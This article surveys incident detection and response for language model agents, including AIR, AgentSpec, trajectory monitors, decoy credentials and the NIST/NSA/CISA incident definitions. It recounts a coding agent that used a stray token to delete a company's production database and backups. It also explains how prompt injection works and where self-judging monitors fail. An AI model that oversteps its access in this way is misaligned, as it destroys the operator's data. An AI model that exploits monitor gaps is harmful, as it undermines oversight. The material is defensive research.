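# Automated incident detection and response for language model agents

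## Agent incidents and the stages of responding to them

Incident response is the part of computer security that begins once prevention has failed. People notice that something is wrong, stop it from getting worse, repair the damage and try to keep it from happening again. This work now extends to language model agents, which are language models that act through outside software, for example by running code, editing files, sending email or changing settings in a cloud account, often with nobody watching each step. Their mistakes change real files, accounts and machines, sometimes faster than a person can react. Automated incident detection and response for agents assigns part of the response work to software, in some designs to the agent that caused the incident.

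### The PocketOS deletion

*An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by Jer Crane, describes an incident on Friday 24 April 2026 at PocketOS, the small company he founded. Car rental firms use its software to run reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. A coding agent (the programming tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6) was doing a routine job in the company's staging environment, the copy of a system where developers try things out. It ran into a credential mismatch and tried to get past it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. The agent found the access token it needed in a file unrelated to the job. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and didn't know that it could also delete volumes. In nine seconds, the agent deleted the production database with a single request, along with,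 as far as Crane could see, the backups, which Railway kept on the same volume.

When Crane asked why, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. That may be true, but the explanation a model gives when asked is weak evidence of what caused its action.

Crane wrote his post before Railway recovered the data, so it does not cover the final outcome. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover anything. PocketOS had restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane had spent the day helping customers rebuild their bookings from Stripe payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. On 27 April he posted that Railway had recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) quotes the later post and describes the restoration as "apparently in full".

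In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes for Railway that the customer is back with all its data. Railway keeps offsite "disaster backups" whether or not a customer has set up backups, and by Railway's account the deletion had only made the ordinary backups look unavailable in the dashboard. Railway has an interest in telling a reassuring story, but Crane, who had been talking to lawyers two days earlier, confirmed that the data was recovered.

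Abdelwahab does not quite say which copy Railway restored from, but a forum thread, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, supplies that detail. In it, docrocket-mad asked for the same kind of recovery after a command inside a database had destroyed its contents, and the accepted answer was no. PocketOS had lost a whole volume, which is an infrastructure-level event, and Railway had a snapshot to restore from. Railway cannot reverse a single command inside a customer's database this way. If the agent had emptied the tables and left the volume alone, Crane might still be working from emails and calendars.

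### How harmless steps add up

An agent works in a loop. The model writes a plan for its next step and issues a tool call, which is a request to outside software. It then reads the result and uses it to plan again. Ordinary software around the model, called the harness, runs this loop and can either pass on a tool call or refuse it. The full record of plans, calls and results is the agent's trajectory.

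*AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) presents a response system that runs inside this loop. It points out that the effects of tool calls accumulate, so actions that each look harmless can together cause harm. The PocketOS trajectory fits this pattern. A developer whose login fails will also look for another credential. Deployment scripts routinely send authenticated requests to Railway, and Abdelwahab notes that Railway answered the agent's request as it would have answered theirs. Deleting a volume can also be routine in a staging environment. The harm came from the combination of a token with far too much authority and the agent's mistake about which volume it was deleting. A check of only the final request's wording would have found a valid command from a valid account.

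Attackers can evade monitoring that checks each step separately. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026), a review of 98 sources on malicious attacks against agents, describes attacks that steer a legitimate task through valid-looking substeps towards a malicious result. Xiao and colleagues describe two further difficulties. Whether an action is safe often depends on intent and context, which a fixed rule captures badly, and agents keep producing new plans, so they keep failing in new ways.

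### The stages of response

Most of the vocabulary comes from Special Publication 800-61, the incident response guide of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, dates the first edition to 2004 and its revisions to 2012 and 2025. The classical version has four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity. Robert Saul of Amazon Web Services listed them in an abstract for a workshop that NIST (2026) held in May. The third phase combines three different jobs, and it helps to treat them separately.

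| Stage | The job | At PocketOS |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Keep backups, limit access, plan who does what | Railway held offsite copies; the token had far more authority than its purpose needed |
| Detection and analysis | Notice the incident and establish what happened | Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes |
| Containment | Halt the harm and prevent its spread | After nine seconds there was little left to halt |
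| Eradication | Remove the cause | Railway made deletions through its programming interface reversible for 48 hours |
| Recovery | Return the affected systems to a safe state | First a three-month-old backup, then the full data by 27 April |
| Learning | Change practice in the light of the incident | Railway began to rethink how it presents the scope of each token |

The eradication row needs a qualification. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced that volumes deleted through the API are now kept for 48 hours, as those deleted from the dashboard already were. This prevents instant, irreversible deletion, but it doesn't stop an agent from finding and using a stray token.

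Revision 3 of the NIST guide keeps these jobs but no longer presents them as a separate cycle that starts when an alarm goes off. According to Nelson, the older guide helped an organisation build incident response as a new function, while revision 3 treats it as integral to the organisation's whole cybersecurity strategy. Revision 3 is a "Community Profile" of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, meaning that it interprets the framework's general security outcomes for incident response teams. The framework's six functions are govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. Preparation spreads across the first three, containment and eradication fall under "respond", and lessons feed back into all six as they arise instead of waiting for a closing review.

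Xiao and colleagues borrow the classical terms but move eradication after recovery and change its meaning. Eradication ordinarily comes first because malware still running on a machine would soon damage the restored files again. AIR contains the harm, repairs it, and then performs what its developers call eradication, which is writing a guardrail rule. The system checks this rule before the agent acts and blocks plans resembling the one that led to the incident. Leaving this step until last does less harm than it would on an infected machine, because AIR tells the agent to end its original task after the repair, and the new rule applies to future tasks. But "eradication" overstates the rule's effect, since the rule blocks similar plans without removing whatever disposition in the model produced the bad one. Much of this step would count as learning in the classical scheme.

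How well the old stages apply to agents is unsettled, and NIST has doubts. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* quotes NIST's report on the May workshop as warning that response life cycles built for conventional software "may fracture or be incomplete". ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* summarises the participants' reasons, which concern nearly every stage. Monitors that watch networks and user accounts may miss a change in a model's behaviour. Isolating one machine may not contain an agent that holds credentials for several connected services. Because a model can respond differently to similar conditions, investigators may be unable to reproduce the incident. NIST plans to update the guide accordingly. An industry group, the Coalition for Secure AI (2026), had already published a response framework for AI in March, with a section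 on aligning it with revision 3.

### Two definitions of an incident

Xiao and colleagues define an incident by the resulting state of the environment. After a tool call, their system checks whether the environment meets a condition written in plain language, for instance that a copy of a sensitive file is in an unprotected directory. The condition does not specify why the copy is there.

NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) start from the agent's conduct instead. On 16 October 2026 the three US agencies published ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train and evaluate highly capable agents. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, an executive order directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence", or SI, in place of "artificial intelligence" in official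 communications and in documents that no statute governs. The term's use in the practices therefore does not imply that the systems are more intelligent than people.

The agencies' central concept is the "SI control incident", which The National Law Review describes as one or more agents taking significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. These measures can be explicit or implicit, but their purpose must be to define the scope of the task or ensure human oversight. A "near-miss" stops short of a control incident but carries a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. The AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas US law defines a cybersecurity incident as one that targets a computer system or its information. As recently as May, Nelson's list of the roles AI could play in an incident had it as a victim, a deceiver or a force-multiplier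 for either side, but did not include an agent that does damage on nobody's behalf.

According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the agencies call an agent's action "uninstructed" when neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed the agent to take it. This excludes actions caused by prompt injection, an attack in which somebody plants instructions in material that the agent will read, such as a web page, an email or the output of a tool. The attack works because a model receives its instructions and the material it reads as text in the same context, with no reliable barrier between them. An agent summarising a web page may find a sentence there telling it to forward its user's files, and do so. Truong-Le and colleagues call this instruction–data confusion, and 52 of the 57 attacks they place in this class take effect when the agent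 processes the attacker's text. The agencies treat actions that result from prompt injection as instructed by the attacker, and they do the same when somebody has deliberately planted a backdoor in the model.

The PocketOS incident would meet either definition in substance, because a production database was missing and both Crane and Abdelwahab say that nobody told the agent to delete it. If a malicious comment in a code file had told the agent to delete the database, the incident would still meet a definition like AIR's, but not the agencies'. An agent might also escape its test environment, look around and change nothing. The agencies would class this as a control incident, or at least a near-miss, but a system that inspects states would detect it only if somebody had written a condition for it.

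The agencies' distinction is defensible, because an injected agent has an attacker behind it and existing cybersecurity guidance already covers attackers. MeriTalk reports that NIST is considering a similar split in its update of SP 800-61, with one part for cybersecurity incidents involving AI and a possible second part for misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. The distinction also helps after an incident, since the remedy for an injection (keeping untrusted text away from powerful tools) differs from the remedy for an agent that oversteps unprompted. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, objects that the definition leaves a gap for the organisations affected. By its count, about half of the recent incidents at AI laboratories reached an outside party, and none of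 the victims it lists was training or evaluating an agent at the time.

The count is the writer's own, and Mitiga is a security vendor, but the objection is sound for the first hours of a response. Whoever finds the database missing does not yet know whether the agent read a planted instruction, and has to stop the agent and restore the data either way. For detection and repair, it is therefore more useful to define an incident broadly, as an unsafe state or unauthorised effect that an agent's actions have already caused, regardless of what triggered those actions.

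### How little work concerns the later stages

Research on agent safety has focused overwhelmingly on the stages before something goes wrong. In a review published in November 2026, Truong-Le and colleagues extracted 452 separate safeguards from their sources and sorted them by type. Of these, 247 were preventive, such as lists of permitted tools and checks on where a piece of software came from, and 141 were detective, such as scanners and the inspection of tool calls. Another 48 were for containment, a category that mostly covers limits an operator sets in advance, such as sandboxes and narrow permissions. The remaining 3.5% consisted of 14 corrective safeguards, which clean up a poisoned memory or roll back a bad software dependency, and 2 for recovery, which includes logging, revocation, notifying those affected and response procedures.

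The exact figures should be read with some caution. Before the reviewers resolved their disagreements, two coders working independently agreed on a safeguard's type in only 69% of the 165 cases they had both coded (a kappa of 0.41, where 0 is the agreement expected from chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The categories also overlap, with audit logs appearing under both detection and recovery. The review covers only malicious attacks, in sources up to July 2026. It excludes ordinary model errors, so it could miss work prompted by accidents like the one at PocketOS. Still, a large share of the safeguards would have to be reclassified to close the gap of 247 to 16, and Xiao and colleagues, who studied agent safety more generally, also found that existing mechanisms focused almost exclusively on prevention.

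The imbalance would matter less if prevention worked. The review identified 660 pairings in which a source explicitly links a safeguard to an attack, and for 382 of them it found no test of whether the safeguard helps. The reviewers rated the protection as strong in 32 of the 278 tested pairings.

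## Incident rules that run inside the agent's loop

AIR acts after a harmful tool call has executed. Developers write incident rules in advance, each describing one kind of damage and how to repair it, and the harness checks these rules while the agent runs. Xiao and colleagues call them "AIR rules" to distinguish them from guardrail rules.

### The parts of a rule

The rules are written in a domain-specific language, a notation designed for a single job. Each rule has a name and three parts. The "trigger" names a tool, and the harness skips the rule unless the agent has just used that tool. The "check" describes, in ordinary English, a condition that counts as an incident. The "remediate" part, also in English, describes the repair, containment first and then recovery.

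The Python interpreter triggers one of the paper's rules, which checks whether a copy of a sensitive file has ended up in an unprotected directory. If so, the remediation is to delete the copy and then make sure that no other sensitive files are exposed in the working directory.

The trigger saves time. Each check requires a language model to answer a question, so without triggers an agent with thirty rules would have to answer thirty questions after every step. The trigger is also the only part of a rule that has to match something exactly. The model determines what counts as "sensitive" or "unprotected" and how to delete a file with the tools it has, so a developer can write the rule without knowing which function the agent will use to copy the file.

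### One step of execution

AIR needs access to the agent's loop at two points, so Xiao and colleagues attached a hook at each, where the harness calls a developer's extra code. The code at the first hook runs after each tool call to detect and repair incidents. The code at the second runs before the agent carries out each step and compares the agent's new plan with the guardrail rules.

Xiao and colleagues built AIR on OpenAI's Agents SDK, a kit for writing agent software. The SDK's *Lifecycle* reference page lists callbacks that run before and after each model call and tool call. The callback after a tool call receives the tool and its result, and for ordinary function tools it can usually access the arguments too. This is enough information to match a trigger and give the model something to examine. The researchers expect the same two hooks to fit other frameworks.

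With the hooks in place, a step runs in this order:

1. The agent writes a plan, calls a tool and receives the result.
2. The harness selects the incident rules whose trigger matches that tool. If there are none, the agent carries on.
3. For each selected rule, the agent judges whether the check holds. It relies on the current state of the environment, which it examines with whatever inspection tools it has, on the latest result, and on a selected part of the recent trajectory.
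4. If no check holds, the agent moves on to its next step.
5. If a check holds, the agent carries out the remediation through its ordinary tools, containment first.
6. The agent ends its original task, and AIR derives a guardrail rule from the incident.

The agent itself judges whether an incident has occurred and makes the repairs. AIR gives it the relevant question at the right moment, along with instructions to follow if the answer is yes. AIR has no separate detector and no repair service with special privileges.

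Inspecting the environment is important because a tool call can have a harmful effect even when its result looks harmless. For example, a command that copies a file typically returns a path or nothing, so an agent that read only the result would have little reason to suspect that it had exposed anything.

### Three worked examples

Xiao and colleagues illustrate the copying rule with a request that has no obvious risk. A user asks a code agent to organise a project directory and prepare a clean report of the system configuration. The agent plans to collect the configuration details and copy several system files into a temporary folder for analysis. It uses Python to copy `/etc/passwd`, which lists the user accounts on a Unix machine, into a folder called `tmp` inside its working directory. The tool call finishes without an error.

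The hook now runs, and the trigger matches because the agent used Python. The agent inspects the environment, finds the copy and judges that a sensitive file is in an unprotected directory. It contains the incident by deleting the copy so nobody else can read it there. For recovery, it searches the working directory for other sensitive files. This search is worth doing because the plan covered several system files and a single copy would have satisfied the check. Once the directory is clean, the agent abandons the report.

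The check leaves the model to decide whether `/etc/passwd` is "sensitive", and administrators would disagree about that. On a modern Unix system every user can read the file, and the password hashes are in a different one, so some would say that there had been no incident. Others would still object to a list of accounts turning up in a project folder that somebody might publish.

The second example takes place in a simulated household. An agent turns on a television, fills a mug with coffee and pours the coffee onto the television. The "pour" action activates a rule that checks whether liquid has gone onto an electrical appliance. The agent switches the television off, which contains the electrical hazard, and then cleans up the spill. Recovery here means that the room is safe again, though the television may well be ruined.

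In the third, a user asks a computer-use agent, which works through a graphical interface, to open an email from "support@secure-update.com" and follow its instructions to verify an account. The click that opens the message triggers a check, in which the agent takes a screenshot and judges whether the sender is untrusted. It decides that the sender is untrusted, so it stops interacting with the message, closes it and deletes it. The agent does this before it has typed a password or followed a link. However, this trigger adds a lot of overhead, because the harness has to run the check after every click, and clicking is most of what a browser agent does.

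Ending the original task clearly makes sense in the phishing case, where continuing would mean obeying the attacker. Xiao and colleagues apply the same policy everywhere because they consider any task with an incident in it already compromised. This seems heavy-handed for the system report. The user's request was legitimate and the agent has removed the stray file, but the user has no report. However, an agent that has just misjudged one step may misjudge the next, and stopping is the less harmful mistake when nobody is watching.

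### Rules written as functions

AIR's rule language has a close ancestor in AgentSpec, which Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025) designed mainly to stop unsafe actions before they happen. Jun Sun worked on both systems. Like an AIR rule, an AgentSpec rule has a trigger and a check, but its check consists of predicates, functions that return true or false. A developer writes them in ordinary code or has a language model write them. Each predicate can examine the user's request and the trajectory so far, and the rule applies only if all of them return true.

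The last part of the rule, "enforce", makes the software stop the agent, ask the user to approve the action, run a predefined action, or have the model reconsider its plan. AgentSpec can intervene before an action, after the agent observes the result, and when the agent finishes its task. It could therefore run a predefined repair after an incident, although Wang and colleagues concentrate on prevention.

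Both papers have a rule about pouring liquids, which makes the difference easy to see.

| | AIR | AgentSpec |
|---|---|---|
| When the rule runs | After the agent has poured | Before the agent pours |
| Check | The model judges whether liquid has gone onto an electrical appliance | A function looks up the target in a list of things that may get wet, such as houseplants |
| Response | Switch off the appliance, clean up, end the task | Stop the agent |

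AgentSpec's predicates are fast and predictable. On average, they take 2.83 milliseconds to evaluate for a code agent and 1.11 milliseconds for a household agent, whereas an AIR check takes several seconds because a language model has to answer it. Each predicate is a function that always gives the same answer for the same input, so a developer can test it like any other software.

Rules that run inside the agent's loop can also work well on hazards that their developers know about. Wang and colleagues wrote 12 rules for 250 risky household tasks, and the pouring rule alone prevented 96 of the scenarios. With the rules switched on, the agent completed no hazardous task in any of the ten categories, while the share of safe tasks it completed fell from 58.62% to 54.26%. But the developers wrote the rules from the test set's descriptions of the risks, so the result is better evidence that the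 rule language can express these hazards than that it would cope with new ones.

The weakness of functions is that they match patterns in an action and may capture little about its consequences. In the code tests, AgentSpec flagged 24 programs for unsafe deserialisation, which means turning stored data back into live objects in a way that can run hidden code. The reviewers let all 24 through because the data was harmless.

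Functions can also be too narrow or too broad. Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 model write some of the rules. For critical configuration files, its code might recognise only the files and directories named in the examples, leaving similar ones unprotected. Given the vague instruction not to pour liquids unsafely, o1 wrote a rule that banned all pouring, even watering houseplants. A careful developer would do better, but would still have to decide in advance which objects the rule should cover.

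A rule written in plain language doesn't have to list every file or function it covers. "A sensitive file" covers a customer database, a private key and a payroll spreadsheet, and the rule still applies if the agent copies the file with a function the developer has never heard of. However, nobody knows exactly which cases the rule covers. The model that applies it may judge the same case differently on another run, and upgrading to a new model can change the meaning of every rule even if the wording stays the same. A developer can test a plain-language rule on many examples, but can't tell from reading it how it will apply to the next one.

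A function seems better than a plain-language rule for detecting damage that software can define exactly, such as a missing database or a payment above a limit, and it can also run after the action. Plain language is most valuable where the harm depends on meaning, as when an email discloses something it shouldn't.

### What the rules can miss

If the agent uses a tool that no rule names, no check runs. The copying rule applies to Python, so an agent that also has a command-line tool could copy the same file with a shell command without triggering the rule. The developer can write a second rule for the command line, but only if they anticipate this case. The SDK may also limit which tools the rules can cover, since OpenAI describes its tool callbacks as firing for "local" tools. A rule for a tool that runs on a provider's servers might never activate unless the developer found another way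 to attach the hook.

The timing of AIR's check also leaves gaps. It runs after a tool call has ended, and one call can do all the damage. At PocketOS, an incident rule could have raised the alarm sooner than Crane did, but it could not have saved the volume. The check can also run too early. If an agent schedules a deletion for midnight, the files are still there when the check runs, so a condition about missing files isn't met.

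Someone also has to foresee a harm before describing it. A developer who, like Crane, didn't know that the token could delete volumes would have had no reason to write a check for that. Plain language makes each check broader, but the checks still cover only harms that somebody has already imagined. A developer could add a catch-all check for whether the agent has damaged something it had no authority to change. This would probably catch some unforeseen harms but raise more false alarms, which Xiao and colleagues also report for the more abstract of their model-written checks.

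The most serious concern is that the agent that caused the incident also decides whether there has been one, and it may still hold the mistaken belief that led to the action. If the PocketOS agent did think it was deleting a staging volume, it could rely on its recent reasoning and answer no when asked whether it had just destroyed production data. It would have to check production to find out, which it could do only if it had a tool for that. In an incident caused by prompt injection, the attacker's text may also be in the recent context that the agent uses to decide.

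In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found that models tended to rate the same action as safer or more correct when it appeared as their own. They tested ten models on coding and tool-use tasks, asking them to rate actions for risk or correctness. They presented each action either in a fresh conversation, as material from the user, or as something the model itself had produced, earlier in the conversation or in the same response.

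The bias was largest when the model had actually generated the action, and it made the ratings less reliable where they were most needed. In one coding experiment, when the model rated patches in a fresh conversation, a randomly chosen working patch had a 0.99 chance of getting a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one. That chance fell to 0.92 when the model rated a patch from its own previous turn, and to 0.89 when it wrote and rated the patch in one response. In a simulation involving confidential email, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a real disclosure 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh conversation, but 0 when the disclosure was its own. Giving models more room to reason did not reliably help.

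AIR's arrangement resembles the previous-turn condition, because the agent acts and then answers a question about what it did. GPT-5, which ran all the agents in AIR's evaluation, was also among the models that Khullar and colleagues tested. But their results do not transfer directly to AIR. Their models mostly rated risk or correctness on a scale, which leaves plenty of room for leniency. AIR's check is closer to a question of fact, such as whether a certain kind of file is in a certain kind of place, and the agent can look to find out. I expect the bias to matter less for the copied file than for a check on whether an email was appropriate to send.

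Xiao and colleagues did not measure this. One of their ablation experiments removed the written repair instructions and the other removed the generation of guardrail rules, but neither replaced the agent with an independent judge. Khullar and colleagues' results suggest an easy improvement, which is to have the model do the check in a fresh conversation, with the action quoted as material to examine. Telling a model that it had written something did not by itself produce the bias, so where the action appears in the conversation deserves more attention than how the question is worded.

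### Proposed remedies

Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that the checks take time and that AIR depends on the quality of the agent's reasoning. They suggest three remedies in the paper's discussion, but the system they evaluated included none of them.

The AIR paper suggests saving time by putting a simple pattern-matching filter in front of the model's check. For a code agent, the harness might run a deletion check only if the code contains a risky call such as `os.remove`. This would make AIR faster but also make its checks narrow again, like function-based rules. Python has several other ways to delete a file, and a program can also run a shell command to do it. If the filter missed one of these, the model's check, which might have caught the deletion, would not run.

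Xiao and colleagues suggest having a small, fast model assess each completed step in parallel, with a short delay before the agent continues. Their aim is speed, and the agent would also no longer judge its own actions. However, a smaller model may interpret steps less accurately, and if it takes longer than the delay, the agent will already have started its next step. OpenAI's developer guide *Guardrails and human review* describes a similar choice for checks on incoming requests. It recommends parallel checks where speed matters more than avoiding wasted work, and blocking checks where letting the agent start is too costly or risky.

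For hard cases, the agent would report how confident it is in its judgement and its repair, and AIR would pass low-confidence cases to a person or a second verifier. This helps only if the agent reports low confidence when it is likely to be wrong. A model that gives its own disclosure of confidential documents a risk score of 0 may not report any doubt, and AIR would then not pass the case on for review.

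For authorised cybersecurity work, where an agent's mistakes can be especially harmful, OpenAI advises developers to give a separate reviewer the exact action and only the context needed to judge it. A person should approve ambiguous or high-risk actions, and the system should refuse the action, or "fail closed", if the review times out or becomes unavailable. This advice concerns actions that the agent has not yet taken, but AIR could use the same arrangement after an action. A separate model would receive the check, the action and the inspected state of the environment, and the agent would stay paused until that model answered. The pause would lose some of the time that a parallel check was meant to save, but that seems reasonable for tools that can delete a database.

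## Detecting that something has gone wrong

AIR has the agent inspect its environment after certain tool calls. A monitor can also read the agent's whole trajectory or use outside signals, such as logs from the systems the agent calls. Each kind of evidence misses some incidents that another would reveal.

### What each kind of evidence shows

The state of the environment is the most direct evidence of damage, and the text of a run can be a poor substitute. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, used a test where an agent serves simulated airline and retail customers, and the final contents of a database determine whether it succeeded. A language model that read each run and judged whether the agent had failed called 99% of the runs failures. Ranking the runs by the probability the model gave to that verdict distinguished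 failures from successes no better than chance, partly because both can end with the same polite hand-off to a human.

Some harms barely change the environment. If an agent reads a customer list and sends it to a stranger, the list itself doesn't change. A change isn't necessarily damage either, because other people and programs alter the same systems. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) uses paired scenarios to distinguish changes that invalidate an agent's action from changes that don't matter.

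A monitor that reads the trajectory can detect trouble earlier. For example, it might notice an agent searching unrelated files for a credential before the agent has used one. However, the trajectory records only what the agent wrote and what its tools returned, and both can mislead. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), which draws on 22 incidents in one live agent system, describes a "fail-plausible" pattern, in which the system turns an internal error into fluent, plausible but false output. A monitor that reads only that output would find no sign of the error.

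Logs kept by the receiving system don't depend on the agent's account of events. Railway's logs could show which token deleted the PocketOS volume and when, but not why, and the request itself was valid. SC Media describes a similar limit in the security software that companies already use to collect logs and monitor machines and accounts. The software's standard rules react to volume, speed and known attack patterns, and an agent can exceed its task without triggering any of them. SC Media recommends giving this software the missing context, such as the agent's identity and the tools its task requires. Most organisations have no register of agents detailed enough for this, so SC Media suggests starting with a manual list of the agents that handle important work.

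### Decoy credentials

A honeytoken is a fake asset planted to detect misuse. *PHANTOM* (2026) lists four classic kinds: user accounts, files, database records and credentials. No legitimate task needs a honeytoken, so a logged attempt to use one is suspicious even if the request looks ordinary. A decoy among PocketOS's files might have raised an alarm before the agent deleted anything, if the agent had tried to use it first.

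Whether a decoy catches an agent depends heavily on where it is placed. In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) had language model agents attack a mock records service. At first, a debug page leaked a real key, and a backup file nearby held a fake one. In both sessions with decoys, the agent took the real key and exported the records in six requests without touching a decoy. Ghifiardi then replaced the leaked key with a fake one. Agents used it in 19 of 20 sessions, and the service cut off their access. These were small models, and the instructions in the second experiment told them where to look, so a decoy that agents have to find by themselves may catch fewer of them.

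In another run, a legitimate agent had the correct key in its instructions but fetched the debug page and used the decoy key it found there instead. Ghifiardi counts this as a false alarm because the decoy was meant for attackers. If the aim is to catch any unauthorised use of a credential, however, the alarm was arguably correct. An agent that uses a stray key in place of its own is behaving much as the PocketOS agent did.

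Developers can also plant decoys in the agent's context. In a prototype described in *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026), the tool software holds the real credentials and the model sees fake ones. If a fake credential appears in the agent's output, it reveals a leak. The method doesn't cover credentials passed as arguments in a tool call, which is how agents often use them. Decoys also don't help when an agent does damage with the access its operator gave it.

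### Training on planted faults

A detector that reads trajectories has to learn what a bad run looks like, but most training collections contain only good ones. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TrajAD*, got round this by damaging good runs. They began with 34,436 sound trajectories from mathematics, reasoning, programming, web browsing and simulated household tasks, and made faulty versions in three steps:

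1. They chose a step, preferably from the middle of the run, and planted a fault in it.
2. A language model wrote the rest of the run so that it followed from the fault.
3. The software labelled the run as anomalous and recorded which step it had altered.

Inserting faults with software produces labels with little effort, since the location of each fault is already known. Some faults make the task fail through bad reasoning or a wrong tool call. Others waste effort with loops and detours, or make the agent carry on when the task is impossible or already finished.

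Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on equal numbers of good and faulty runs to make a detector called TrajAD. It reads the task and the trajectory, including the agent's reasoning and the tools' results. It then classifies the run as normal or anomalous and, if the run is anomalous, gives the number of the first faulty step. In use, the harness would run the detector at fixed intervals. If the detector found a fault, the harness would halt the agent before its next step and use the step number to decide how far to roll back.

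Researchers usually score such detectors by precision, recall and F1. Precision is the share of alarms that are real, and recall is the share of real anomalies that raise an alarm. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), so it is high only when both are high. TrajAD had an F1 of 81.8%, averaged over normal and anomalous runs, compared with 70.4% for the same model without the extra training.

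Finding the exact fault was harder. TrajAD named the right step and gave a roughly matching description in 53.8% of cases, though none of the untrained models reached 10%. A harness that returned to whichever step TrajAD named would sometimes keep the fault or throw away good work. When the researchers left household tasks out of the training data, TrajAD still detected faults in them almost as well (F1 of 83.1% instead of 83.8%), but the rate at which it located them exactly fell from 52.5% to 38.3%.

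Faults may be easier to spot in the test than in live use, because each faulty test run includes the steps that followed the fault. A monitor that halts the agent before its next step doesn't have that information. Many of the anomalies are also not incidents. For example, a household agent that repeats a cleaning action wastes some time but doesn't require an emergency response.

### Learning what normal looks like

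Other detectors learn from good runs and flag departures from them. *Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) trains a small neural network on 5,752 good trajectories. The network checks whether a plan fits its task by converting each into a list of 128 numbers. Training moves a task's list closer to that of its own plan and further from those of other plans. The network also checks whether the plan's steps form a sensible sequence by compressing the plan and then reconstructing it. The reconstruction is less accurate for sequences unlike those in the training data, so a larger error indicates a more unusual sequence.

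In one faulty test plan, an agent working on a phone account checks roaming charges, upgrades a handset, adds international calling, transfers a business line, and then searches for new applications to download. That search might be reasonable in another task, but it has nothing to do with this customer's request.

Trajectory Guard's F1 was 0.88 on one synthetic test set and 0.94 on another. On a separate validation set, training for both task fit and reconstruction gave an F1 of 0.92, compared with 0.82 for task fit alone and 0.75 for reconstruction alone. A check took 32 milliseconds on a graphics processor, while language model judges called over the internet took 557 to 735. F1 fell from 0.96 on plans of two to five steps to 0.87 on plans of eleven or more, because the detector compresses every plan into 128 numbers, regardless of length.

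Advani's detector is fast partly because it reads little. Advani defines a trajectory as a sequence of action steps, without the tools' results, so deleting the wrong volume can look just like deleting the right one.

TraceAegis does read results. Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *TraceAegis*, collect tool calls at a gateway, which is software that sits between the agent and its tools and logs what passes in each direction. The detector therefore doesn't need the agent's prompts or reasoning. It builds its picture of normal behaviour in stages:

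1. It compares normal runs to work out which tools have to come before others. A clinic agent looks up symptoms before fetching a department's checklist, but it can fetch the orthopaedic and psychiatric checklists in either order.
2. It splits each run into small units, such as the calls that lead from the symptoms to one department.
3. A language model summarises the conditions for each unit, for instance that knee or arm pain leads to orthopaedics.

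A new run triggers an alarm if it contains an unfamiliar unit, or a familiar one under the wrong conditions, such as choosing the ear, nose and throat department for foot pain.

TraceAegis's accuracy depends heavily on the language model it uses. On the clinic data, its F1 was 0.81 with Gemma-3-27B and 0.97 with DeepSeek-V3, both higher than when the same model judged the runs unaided. In a second scenario, company purchasing, it caught all 150 runs with unfamiliar sequences whichever model it used. It did worse when the sequence was familiar but the details were wrong, as when a service request went to the equipment division. Even with the best models, it missed 20 of the 150 runs of this kind.

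Both test agents follow fairly fixed workflows, which suits this method. A coding agent may never follow the same sequence of steps twice, so a detector that treats unfamiliar sequences as suspicious would probably raise frequent false alarms.

### Estimating the risk of an unsafe state

ProbGuard (Wang and Wei, 2025), first called Pro2Guard, aims to raise the alarm before any damage occurs. A human expert chooses a handful of yes-or-no facts about the environment as its input. The paper gives the example of a household agent that must not leave the kitchen for too long while the stove is on. The facts are whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen and whether its absence has exceeded the limit. Each possible combination of answers is a state.

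ProbGuard records the agent's runs and counts how often each state leads to each other state. For example, when the agent was in the kitchen with the stove off, it turned the stove on in 31 of 184 recorded transitions (about 17%). These frequencies form a discrete-time Markov chain, a model in which the chance of each next state depends only on the present one. For household agents, ProbGuard adds one to the count of every possible transition so that those missing from the recorded runs don't get a probability of zero.

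The software then calculates the probability of staying safe from each state. This is an average over the possible next states, weighted by how likely each one is:

P(safe from s) = Σ P(s → s′) × P(safe from s′)

ProbGuard estimates the probability that an agent will avoid an unsafe state. The probability is 0 if the agent is already in the unsafe state and 1 if the agent can't reach it from its current state. ProbGuard intervenes when the probability falls below a chosen threshold. In one example, the estimate is 0.86 and the threshold is 0.9, so ProbGuard adds a warning to the agent's prompt, and the agent can turn off the stove before it leaves.

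Intervening can make an agent safer, but the agent then completes fewer tasks. In simulated household tasks without a monitor, the agent behaved unsafely in 40.6% of cases and completed 59.4% of its tasks. Halting it whenever the estimate fell below 0.9 reduced unsafe behaviour to 2.6% and completion to 10.4%. Warning it at the same threshold reduced unsafe behaviour to 14.1% and completion to 47.7%.

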